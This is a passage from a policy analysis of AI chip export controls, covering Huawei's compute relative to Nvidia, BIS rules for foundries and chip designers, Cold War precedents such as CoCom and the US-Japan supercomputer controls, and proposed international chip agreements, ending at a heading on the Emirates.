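In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarised a forecast by Venkat Somala: Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. It may seem odd that the share falls while Chinese memory production rises. Epoch AI's figures explain it as the product of two ratios. By 2028 Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte:

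11 × 9 ≈ 99

This leaves Huawei with about a hundredth of Nvidia's output. The ratios for 2026 are 73 and nearly 3, which would give Huawei only about half a percent. The ceiling for that year is higher, at 4%, perhaps because Huawei still has foreign memory to use. Even if Huawei obtained smuggled memory equal to ten times its entire domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

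The comparison with Nvidia is useful for judging who leads in AI, but less useful for judging what China can do, because even 4% of Nvidia's output is hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents a year. Rated speed also overstates how well some chips perform. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Nvidia's B200 moves data between memory and processor almost twice as fast as the Ascend 910C. This speed, called memory bandwidth, matters most when a model handles long texts. In Chinese chips, it grew by about 24% a year between 2017 and 2025, according to the same analysis.

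Huawei does not yet supply other countries on any scale. In April 2026 Epoch AI assigned all Ascend chips to Chinese customers because it had no evidence of significant sales abroad. China's few orders for American chips also show its interest in its own. In November 2026 the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy under licence (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent also thought China was "probably many years behind", though he was defending his government's policy.

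### What happens when only one supplier refuses

One supplier's ban can fail even when nobody breaks it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the world makes 10 million H100-equivalents a year, 8 million by supplier A and 2 million by supplier B. One buyer wants 2 million, and everyone else together wants 8 million. Before the ban, the buyer gets its chips from A.

Now A's government forbids sales to this buyer, and B's does not. A has 2 million chips left over. B can sell its whole output to the barred buyer, and B's former customers can turn to A for the chips it has left over:

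- Before the ban, the buyer has 2 million chips from A, and everyone else has 6 million from A and 2 million from B.
- After the ban, the buyer has 2 million chips from B, and everyone else has 8 million from A.

The buyer ends up with as many chips as before. It probably pays more, because B is now its only source, and A may have to offer B's former customers a discount to get them to switch. Nobody has smuggled any chips, and A's inspectors would find nothing wrong at any of A's customers.

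The outcome is different if B's chips are worse. If slower memory and weaker software make each one only half as useful in practice, the buyer's 2 million chips do the work of 1 million of A's. B's former customers now have A's better chips, so the ban shifts computing power from the barred buyer to everyone else, even though neither side's chip count changes.

B's capacity matters just as much. If B makes only 200,000 chips a year, it can cover a tenth of what the buyer wants, however willing it is to sell. The general rule is

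computing power available to the buyer = B's output × usefulness of B's chips + home production + diversion

and the ban reduces the quantity only if this sum is smaller than what the buyer wanted. Leaving out home production and diversion, the cases compare as follows.

| Rule | B's output | Usefulness of B's chips | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A refuses | 2 million | 100% | 2 million |
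| Only A refuses | 2 million | 50% | 1 million |
| Only A refuses | 200,000 | 100% | 200,000 |
| Only A refuses | 200,000 | 50% | 100,000 |
| A and B both refuse | any | any | 0 |

Whether a small outside supplier matters depends on how its output compares with the barred buyer's demand, not with the world market. AMD had only 5% of the computing power in Voronoi's ranking, but at that quarter's rate it would ship about 900,000 H100-equivalents a year, 1.7 times what Huawei produced in 2025. If a ban covered only Nvidia, AMD could undo much of it by selling to China.

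A supplier of Cambricon's present size would make little difference unless it could grow. Starting from 200,000 chips a year, B would have to double its output four times to pass 2 million, so its impact depends mainly on how quickly it can get factory capacity and memory. If it relies on A's foundry or memory maker for these, A's government can limit B's growth. The buyer's purpose also matters. A company that wants to answer users' questions with a finished model can often make do with slower chips, while one training a leading model needs many fast chips that work closely together.

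The example also assumes that customers can switch freely, but B's customers have contracts and have written software for B's chips, and A may have a waiting list. The ban would therefore hurt the buyer more in its first year than later.

No large supplier outside China plays B's part today, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are all subject to American law. Until November 2026, though, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad, which gave them much the same result as a second supplier. If a common rule also closed gaps like this one, a barred buyer would have only diversion and home production left. Epoch AI's median estimates for 2025 put the two at similar levels, with 480,000 H100-equivalents diverted and 530,000 from Huawei.

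### Chips from TSMC that reached Huawei

Some of Huawei's output was only partly domestic. Epoch AI notes that until the United States tightened its rules, Huawei relied on imported high-bandwidth memory for its Ascend chips and on TSMC for their logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. American rules had kept TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020, so Huawei got the dies through another TSMC customer.

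In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Press reports traced the order to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was then allowed to use TSMC. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo and 15 other entities to its Entity List, 14 under China and two under Singapore (BIS, 2025).

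A disagreement about Huawei's production in 2025 suggests how much the foreign parts mattered. The US Commerce Department put production at 200,000 chips, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. If so, about three quarters of that year's Ascend chips contained a foreign die or foreign memory. The department's figure may also have been too low.

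Foundries can find such orders hard to spot. Since 2023 BIS had told them to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, whatever the customer claimed. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit. A customer could also have another company package several harmless-looking dies into a more powerful product. Contracts sometimes kept the foundry from examining the design file, and a foundry that could read the file might still struggle to work out the chip's speed.

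### Approved and authorized designers

BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. Since January 2025, foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that any logic chip made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or a newer one is a controlled data-centre chip, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. Customers cannot misstate the node, because the foundry knows which process it is using.

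The presumption would cover most modern phone processors, so the rule offered three ways to overcome it. A designer on one of two trusted lists could attest that the chip was below the performance threshold, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025). The foundry could itself package the chip outside China and the other D:5 countries and vouch for its characteristics, or an approved packaging company could do so.

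The trusted designers are either "approved" or "authorized". An "approved" designer has applied to BIS, and a committee of American officials has examined it and put it on a published list. "Authorized" status is provisional and applies, without an individual decision, to any designer with headquarters in Taiwan or a country in A:1 or A:5, two groups of American partners, provided that it has no base or parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The designer must also give the foundry information about its orders, which the foundry passes on to BIS under *Reporting requirements for “front-end fabricators” producing “applicable advanced logic integrated circuits”* (2025). The foundry does not have to file these reports for a designer that is also "approved".

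Originally, a designer that wanted to keep its provisional status after 13 April 2026 had to apply to BIS for full approval. Days before that date, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026, partly to give the bureau more time to process applications. Applicants keep the status for 180 days. A designer that BIS has not approved by then loses it, even if the delay is the bureau's fault.

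The November 2026 rule greatly tightened restrictions on chip designers that are neither "approved" nor "authorized". Foundries must now obtain a licence before shipping these designers' advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, according to National Law Review. For some designers, the rule also removed the routes that relied on the foundry's or packaging company's own word. Whether a designer is affected depends on where it or its ultimate parent is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Those affected include designers from China and from the five countries newly subject to licences, such as Singapore and Malaysia.

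Rules that rely on existing country lists can put Israeli chip designers at a disadvantage. Israel is in neither A:1, which largely follows the membership of an older export-control arrangement that Israel never joined, nor A:5. Designers headquartered there could not become "authorized" under the 2025 rule either, but that mattered less because lacking the status did not yet by itself trigger a worldwide licence requirement. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved, though they can still apply for approval. The Biden administration's abandoned 2025 framework had also placed Israel below the closest allies, in a second tier with about 150 other countries (Holland & Knight, *New Export Controls Could Affect Israeli AI Industry*, 2025).

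The new rule may also slow chips that have nothing to do with AI. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had paused several shipments, for Chinese and other designers, while it checked their compliance. An anonymous source told the newspaper that phone processors and chips for self-driving cars were affected, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) adds that TSMC has not confirmed the pause and that nobody has said how many shipments it involved. The reach down to 16-nanometre chips dates from 2025, although Tom's Hardware presents it as new. The November change was to how the presumption can be overcome.

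Analysts quoted in UDN's *美國 BIS 祭出 AI 新規 法人評估對台半導體供應鏈影響有限*, a Taiwanese report, expect little harm to the island's leading foundries and packaging companies, because most of their revenue comes from American cloud companies and large designers on the approved list. They also expect more paperwork and some late deliveries. The mood was more anxious in South Korea, where 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reported concern for Samsung's foundry and for Korean packaging companies, which had used the approved-packager route to handle orders from designers in third countries quickly. A foundry trying to win business from TSMC depends more on new and little-known customers, which the rule makes hardest to serve.

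## What earlier supplier agreements achieved

For most of the Cold War, Western governments used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to decide together which advanced technology their companies could sell to communist countries. They set it up in November 1949 and dissolved it in 1994. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA, 1979) described CoCom as an informal and largely secret arrangement with no legal force, and doubted that its members had ever put their agreement in writing. The United States and Japan later ran a narrower arrangement for supercomputers, which is the closest precedent for an agreement on AI chips.

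### CoCom's lists and its veto

By 1953 CoCom had fifteen members: the United States, Japan and most of NATO. They kept one list for weapons, one for nuclear items, and one for industrial goods with possible military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which had three parts. Members agreed not to sell goods in the first part to communist countries without the others' consent. They could sell limited quantities of goods in the second part. These limits were the closest CoCom came to the national allocations in the abandoned 2025 framework for AI chips. Members had to report sales of goods in the third part and monitor how buyers used them.

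The embargo list grew and shrank with the political climate. It had 86 items in 1949, 285 during the Korean War and 118 by mid-1958. Members reviewed it every three or four years.

The members' representatives met in Paris once a week to consider exceptions. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied through its government, and every member had to agree. In 1977 the members had 1,087 requests before them, of which they approved 836 and rejected 31. The United States objected to 30 of the 31 rejected requests, although it had also submitted more than a third of all requests. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it persuaded the other members to allow no exceptions for the Soviet Union, according to a 1987 study by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science.

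The veto gave each government power over its competitors' sales. French officials complained to OTA that a member could block exports of a product until its own industry had learned to make it. Members were supposed to answer a request within 18 days, but American reviews often took much longer. Some foreign companies thought the United States was deliberately holding up its rivals, while others blamed a cumbersome bureaucracy.

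CoCom could not punish a government that ignored a refusal. A member could declare a "national interest exception" and go ahead with the sale. An American official said this happened only about a dozen times in 30 years. Governments more often kept a difficult sale off the agenda and settled it privately, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China. American executives suspected that some allies also let companies evade the rules. They often cited a sale of French semiconductor technology to Poland, but OTA found most such evidence circumstantial or anecdotal.

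At first, American aid helped persuade the allies to comply with controls on exports to the Eastern bloc. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of the region's trade with Eastern Europe. The US Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to countries that sold restricted goods to the Eastern bloc, but no president ever carried out the threat. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid.

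CoCom nevertheless lasted almost four more decades, partly because its members wanted their competitors restrained too. A company loses less by refusing an order if no rival can accept it. Some West German officials thought Japan would be less careful without CoCom, and French and German officials told OTA that companies watched foreign rivals for forbidden sales.

### Import certificates and countries outside CoCom

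A buyer in a friendly country could resell controlled goods to the Soviet Union. CoCom members guarded against this with import certificates and delivery verification. The buyer promised its own government that it would import the goods and not re-export them without permission, and the government issued a certificate recording that promise. The seller's government could require this certificate before granting an export licence. After the goods arrived, the seller's government could also ask for a document from the importing country's authorities confirming delivery.

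Austria and Hong Kong also used the procedure, according to the National Academies. The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 748* still provided for it in December 2024.

The two documents linked the exporting and importing governments but covered only the first delivery. A buyer could still divert the goods a year later, and neither document would show that the seller had misdescribed them. The promise also depended on the reliability of the government that made it. The National Academies reported in 1991 that British officials had called East European guarantees against diversion "suspect at best".

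Neutral countries were a bigger gap in the controls, because some of them made the same products as CoCom members. In 1979 Sweden and Switzerland were cooperating informally but unpredictably. In the 1980s the United States began to offer companies in such countries American technology with fewer licences or shorter waits if the country's export controls were comparable in practice to those of CoCom members. An amendment to US export law, known as section 5(k), allowed the United States to treat these countries like members.

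Austria, Finland and Switzerland strengthened their controls and received these benefits, and Singapore received some of them. None of the four had to join an organisation directed against the Soviet bloc, which would have been awkward for the neutral states. Singapore was more a trading hub than a rival producer, so the United States mainly needed its help policing re-exports.

### The Toshiba and Kongsberg sale

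In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold a shipyard in Leningrad four large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls. CoCom's rules prohibited selling machines this precise, so Toshiba Machine described a simpler model in its licence application, and the Japanese authorities did not notice. CoCom learned of the sale in late 1985 from a man who had worked for the trading company involved, and the affair became public in 1987.

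American officials said that the new propellers made Soviet submarines quieter and harder to track. It is uncertain how much the machines contributed, because Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned over the affair. A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine and gave two of its employees suspended sentences, and Japan raised its penalties for illegal exports.

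CoCom left punishment to national courts, and the Japanese court's fine was small. In 1988 the US Congress imposed harsher penalties. For three years, it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary and, with some exceptions, barred both parent companies from American government contracts. The American market was worth far more to Toshiba than its Soviet contract, so losing access to it was a more serious threat than the fine.

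### How much CoCom slowed the Soviet Union

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress, argues that CoCom's impact became clear when the Eastern bloc's collapse confirmed that its technology was poor. This is weak evidence on its own, because a planned economy might have fallen behind even without an embargo.

The record on computers is somewhat better evidence. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) cites a joint American and Russian study from 1991, which found that Russian manufacturers could not yet match Intel's 386 processor. Almost every American desktop computer had one by then. Buying abroad apparently did not close the gap. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the American government, found few examples of hostile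 countries covertly acquiring and using Western high-performance computers during the Cold War. It called the controls "effective beyond reasonable expectations", though it could not count cases that stayed secret.

### The supercomputer arrangement with Japan

In the early 1980s, Japanese companies began to compete with American supercomputer makers. CoCom restricted sales to communist countries, but a supercomputer could help any state design nuclear weapons. So in 1984 the United States and Japan, which together had almost the whole market, agreed to control sales to other countries as well.

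For the first seven years, the United States and Japan controlled a list of the ten or so fastest machines. They did not publish the terms, and American manufacturers came to see the licensing decisions as arbitrary. The manufacturers also complained that Japan enforced the rules less strictly, and that this let Japanese companies sell where American ones could not.

In June 1991 the governments replaced the list with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops). Like total processing performance (TPP), this measure accounts for the length of the numbers a machine works on. Each government had 30 days to review the other's licence applications. They would also consult before every sale to a country of concern, according to Fitzwater (1991), in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls*. The arrangement had five levels of safeguards. The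 two suppliers applied no controls to each other and few to allies such as Britain. Buyers in South Korea and Sweden needed a security plan, other buyers also needed a certificate from their government, and buyers in countries such as Iran could generally expect a refusal.

A security plan made the buyer responsible for preventing misuse of its own computer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* gives the standard American terms from a later period. The buyer had to keep the computer in a secure building, monitor it around the clock, and check programs and users against the licence. It also had to keep usage logs for two years and admit American inspectors at short notice. It needed permission to upgrade the computer, resell it or let anyone use it remotely. The United States could therefore regulate remote access through conditions on the hardware licence,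 as it has done again in the November 2026 rule for data centres.

Early supercomputers suited such controls. According to Johnston, they were few, large and dependent on prolonged vendor support, so a buyer could hardly acquire and run one in secret. The arrangement became harder to maintain as ordinary computers improved. The first three thresholds below come from Goodman and colleagues, and the later American ones for China, Russia and similar destinations come from McLoughlin and Fergusson.

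| Date | Level at which controls applied |
|---|---|
| 1984 | a list of about ten models, with new machines added above 100 million floating-point operations per second |
| June 1991 | 195 Mtops |
| February 1994 | 1,500 Mtops |
| 1996 | 2,000 Mtops for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| February 2000 | 6,500 Mtops for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones |
| March 2002 | 190,000 Mtops |

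The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in eleven years, doubling about every 13 months, but it often lagged behind the market. By 2004 most new desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, four to eight times the level that had defined a supercomputer ten years earlier.

Each increase required the two suppliers to agree, and their interests diverged. In 1993 the United States wanted to raise the threshold to 2,000 Mtops, but it was set at 1,500. McLoughlin and Fergusson attribute this to Japanese protests, while Johnston credits lobbying by the American government's arms control agency. Both may have played a part. In July 1995 the State Department proposed ending the arrangement, which the United States had started, unless Japan accepted a still higher threshold, according to a memo described in Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* (1995),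 an opinion piece opposing the change.

Goodman and colleagues examined whether any threshold still made sense. A useful threshold has to be above the performance of machines that sell too widely to control, but below the performance that important military work requires. In mid-1995 they put the limit of controllability at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. Some weapons research required at least about 7,000 Mtops, and a group of military operations about 10,000, so there was still room for a threshold. But they expected the limit of controllability to reach 7,500 Mtops by 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

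The study influenced the American decision to relax the controls in 1996. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the government's auditor, the GAO, found that the study lacked evidence for its conclusion that exports of these computers could not be controlled, and that it had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them. Desktop computers soon passed the disputed performance levels, but that does not show that the government had to relax the controls as early as it did.

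Under the 1996 rules, an exporter could sell many of these machines to civilian buyers in Russia and China without a licence, and had to judge for itself whether the buyer was civilian. Silicon Graphics, a Californian manufacturer, sold several computers to a Russian institute that designed nuclear weapons. The company said it had not known about the weapons work, although the institute disclosed it on its own website. Another Russian weapons laboratory obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules. The United States demanded them back, but after two years of negotiation it accepted their transfer to a commercial computing centre in the same town. It had more success with China, which returned a Sun Microsystems computer that a Hong Kong distributor had sold to a military research institute.

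Denying a sale had drawbacks too. The American company Cray applied to sell India a supercomputer in 1990, and the deal collapsed in 1993 after a long review. By then India had built its own machine and offered it for sale in competition with Cray. Industry lobbyists called this a disaster. Supporters of the controls replied that the delay had slowed India's nuclear weapons work, and that no other country had taken the sale from Cray.

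The arrangement with Japan seems to have faded away as what it covered disappeared. The Commerce Department still cited it in early 2001, but two years earlier the department had seen "a decreasing probability" that American computer controls would achieve their aim.

### Wassenaar and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

CoCom ended soon after the Soviet Union did, because its members could no longer agree on which countries to restrict exports to. In 1996 they and other states, including Russia, founded the Wassenaar Arrangement to control exports of conventional weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses. Its members agree on common lists of goods to control, but each government decides for itself whether to allow a sale. Governments report certain refusals to the other members within 60 days. Another member may then sell the buyer the same product, a practice known as undercutting,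 and the refusing government can only object.

CoCom and Wassenaar have both required unanimity, but one objection in CoCom could stop the sale of a listed item, whereas one objection in Wassenaar can stop members from listing the item. According to Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major additions to its lists since 2022, and Russia has used its veto there and in other export-control groups.

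Discussions of semiconductors and quantum computers at the Wassenaar Arrangement led to controls that the European Union and individual states then adopted on their own. Members can use the forum to develop a common rule even when Russia blocks its formal adoption. This works only for governments that attend, and in March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to the meetings.

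The Nuclear Suppliers Group, founded in 1975, puts more obligations on the buyer. The year before, India had tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The group's guidelines require a government that buys listed nuclear equipment to promise not to use it for explosives, to protect it physically and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The same conditions apply if that government passes the equipment on.

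Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines have generally required a buyer without recognised nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all its nuclear activities. The United States had adopted this condition alone in 1978. Johnston reports that supporters of tight controls cited this as proof that a leading supplier can eventually persuade others to follow, though European and Russian exporters took about 12 years to adopt the condition.

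The guidelines are not legally binding either. Members tell one another when they refuse a dual-use export, and have agreed to consult before approving a sale that another member has refused. In 2001 Russia supplied fuel to an Indian reactor, although nearly all the other members considered this contrary to the guidelines, and Russia remained in the group. In 2008 the members exempted India from the rule on full inspections after the United States pressed them to.

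The group's effect is hard to separate from that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required most buyers to accept inspections anyway. The lists also had gaps. Pakistan built its uranium enrichment plant partly with components from European companies, and the lists did not yet cover some of those components.

### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

AI chips sell in much larger numbers than supercomputers did. In 1977, CoCom's members approved exceptions worth $214 million, an average of about $256,000 each. In today's money, that average is roughly the price of one or two servers with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. In a single quarter at the end of 2025, Nvidia shipped the equivalent of well over 100,000 servers with eight B200s each. Governments could not unanimously review every sale of that size, nor would they need to, because most chips go to a few large American companies.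 But they would still have to review thousands of orders or agree on rules that decide most cases automatically.

Buyers can also combine small computers into a more powerful one. The computers Silicon Graphics sold to the Russian laboratory had a capability of about 4,500 Mtops, but American auditors thought the laboratory could combine them to reach 9,000 or even 14,000. Makers design AI chips to work together in this way, so limiting the capability of each chip does little without also limiting the number of chips.

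However, supply is easier to control now than it was in the 1990s. Manufacturers all over the world could then build fast computers from ordinary processors, and a seller of small computers could become a supercomputer supplier by adding more of them. Today nearly all of the best AI chips come from one foundry and use memory from three companies, and a new AI chip designer has to find factory capacity before it can become a supplier.

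AI chips become outdated quickly, which weakens an agreement's performance thresholds but also limits the damage from diverted chips. CoCom's members could leave a list unchanged for three years, but an AI chip may have a faster successor within one or two. Members of a chip agreement would therefore have to revise its thresholds often, and each revision would give companies and governments another chance to argue for a looser rule. But a buyer of AI chips has to keep replacing them to stay near the frontier, whereas a propeller-milling machine can remain useful for decades. This advantage may be smaller than release dates suggest, since black-market prices in China rose in 2026 even for old chips.

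How long controls on computing stay useful also depends on their purpose. Designing a particular weapon takes a roughly fixed amount of computation, so the supercomputer controls lost their value in the 1990s, once cheaper computers could do it. A fixed threshold meant to prevent a specific military use of AI will eventually fail in the same way, as chips get cheaper and software gets more efficient. A limit on quantity can stay useful for longer if the aim is to keep a rival from training models as advanced as the leading ones, because the computation needed rises with the leaders' spending.

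## Choosing the form of an agreement

States that want to control AI chips together have to agree on who joins, what members gain, who decides whether a buyer qualifies, and how members treat non-members. CoCom gave each member a veto over sales, while the nuclear suppliers put conditions on buyers. Since 2023, researchers have designed several condition-based arrangements for AI. Governments have so far produced a loosely worded declaration and some bilateral deals.

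### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to states that comply with the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards. A new International AI Agency would set standards for training the most advanced models, such as risk assessments, protection against theft and independent tests, and would check whether each state enforces them. Members of the chip agreement would refuse to sell large quantities of leading chips to any state that failed the check, until it corrected the failure.

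Belfield describes four phases. In the first, companies would report every transfer of a leading chip to a registry, which could start with just Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. In the second, auditors would check the records at random. In the third, chips would carry security features that make diverted ones easier to find or harder to use. Only in the fourth would members make access to chips depend on the agency's findings. The states that already run export controls could therefore begin without the agency, and their controls would improve even if it were never founded. Completing all four phases could take decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed about ten years later, and governments agreed on a model for inspections only in the early 1970s.

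Belfield gives several reasons why states would comply. Chips go out of date quickly, so a state cannot stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long. Supply is also more concentrated than in the nuclear trade. Each controlled dual-use nuclear product has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making a chip have only one. States that regulate their own AI companies would also not want to lose business to a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers with lax rules. The restrictions would affect fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

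### What has changed since 2024

The design assumes that smugglers divert few chips. Most assessments supported that assumption when Belfield was writing in September 2024, but Epoch AI later estimated that smuggling supplied roughly a third of the computing power inside China. A threat to withhold chips is therefore weaker against China than Belfield supposed. It is probably still mostly effective against smaller states, which have no comparable network of resellers and want large, visible data centres that the manufacturer will service.

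Belfield also assumed that all the key producing states are American allies. The firms with no good substitute are still in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and Chinese production remains far behind. But these governments may not want the same rule, and neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed the San Francisco Declaration.

United States policy has moved furthest from what Belfield expected. He described its controls as cutting China off from all advanced chips, with enough bipartisan support to last for the foreseeable future. By May 2026, American officials had reportedly approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies, although China had joined no system of safeguards. These approvals weaken the proposal more than the smuggling does, because a state that can buy chips without accepting inspections has little reason to admit inspectors.

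### Certifying states and sharing benefits

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed that an International AI Organization certify whole jurisdictions and leave each state to supervise its own companies. Certified states would ban imports of goods from uncertified jurisdictions if the supply chain involved AI, and could refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised hardware. The organisation could make both bans a condition of certification, so a state that kept trading with uncertified jurisdictions would risk losing its own certificate. The proposal draws partly on civil aviation, where an international body audits governments' supervision of airlines, and partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

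One certificate covers every company in a country, which takes much less work than licensing companies one at a time. It also gives the government a strong reason to police its resellers, because a few smugglers could endanger the whole country's supply. But restricting that supply would also hurt honest companies, which makes the penalty hard to use.

Unlike an export ban, the import ban could put pressure on a state that needs no foreign chips but sells goods abroad. But customs officers would find it hard to apply, because AI may soon have helped design or ship almost any product. Trager and colleagues also limited their proposal to civilian AI. Governments are more likely to accept this than inspections of military projects, but a chip sold to a certified state's civilian data centre could still be used for military work.

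*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) puts more emphasis on what outsiders would receive. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. The United States and its allies would regulate their own advanced AI, share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with states that would otherwise miss out, and coordinate so that non-members could not undercut either commitment. Control over chips would mainly serve this last purpose. The benefits need not be hardware. A poor country might gain more from cheap access to a finished model than from permission to buy chips it cannot afford, and sharing a model over a network transfers no chips that anyone could divert.

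### A treaty with China as a founding member

Belfield thought an agency of American allies without China was the most likely outcome. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) instead propose a treaty that the United States and China would lead through an Executive Council. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) a likely cause of human extinction. Their November 2025 draft would halt progress towards it everywhere, including in the two leading countries.

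Members of the treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those above 10²². To enforce these limits, they would require authorisation for every transfer of AI chips, track each transfer, deny sales to states outside the treaty by default, and possibly cap production. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. One server with eight B200s counts as about 20, so the rule would apply to almost any company that runs its own modern AI servers. The treaty would also change the meaning of diversion, since an American firm would break the rules by moving such a server from a monitored site to an unmonitored one in the same city.

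Scher and colleagues want nearly every state to join, because they argue that an agreement with fewer members could not achieve a halt. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Members would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against states that refuse to join and, as a last resort, would disrupt a dangerous project themselves.

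Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and that it would give up useful AI capabilities, surrender the American lead and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. A government would accept these drawbacks only if it shared much of their view of the danger. But the treaty has one advantage over Belfield's design, which is that China would help enforce it, whereas a club formed without China would have the largest barred buyer working against it.

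### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on technology supply chains, has the widest membership and the fewest obligations of any arrangement that governments have tried. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the founding declaration of December 2025. The participants "recognize", "encourage", "believe" and "intend", but do not commit to refusing or licensing any sales. They promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the whole range of AI technology, but do not say what makes a partner trusted or how much it may buy. On enforcement, they "understand the importance of coordinating" their policies.

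A second, undated version of the *Pax Silica Declaration*, on the Lithuanian government's website, is milder still. In the first version, the participants sought to protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". The second version omits that phrase, refers to "cooperation" rather than coordination on enforcement and to "excessive" rather than "coercive" dependencies, and does not mention President Trump. The milder wording seems to have become standard, because the San Francisco Declaration, as published by Tulsa Today, repeats the second version's sentence on enforcement almost word for word and attributes it to the Pax Silica Declaration. Governments that did not want to name an adversary could sign the second version more easily.

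With the additions of June 2026, the initiative had more than doubled in size. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature on 25 June, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Union* timeline records ten new signatories that day. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 members, including the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Kazakhstan and Costa Rica. It also reports that 35 countries signed a separate declaration on the opportunities of AI. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, attended the founding summit as a guest but is not on the list of members.

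The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, observed in March that Pax Silica had no licensing requirements. In November, the San Francisco Declaration added a shared description of what needs protecting, including the software, materials and knowledge behind AI as well as the goods, but it added no licensing requirements. One of its proposed working groups would deal with supply chains and another with security, but none has the specific task of harmonising export licences.

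The United States, meanwhile, kept control of its own decisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule that imposed licence requirements on Singapore and four other states, reserves the Commerce Department's right to add countries to the list after consulting other American officials. The department also says it may downgrade the export status of states that tolerate evasion. No Pax Silica body reviews these decisions, and a member that disagrees can only complain to Washington.

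The declaration may still be useful. Officials who meet regularly in working groups can compare lists and share suspicions about buyers. CoCom also began as an informal arrangement, but its members agreed at the start on which goods they would not sell.

### The agreement with the Emirates

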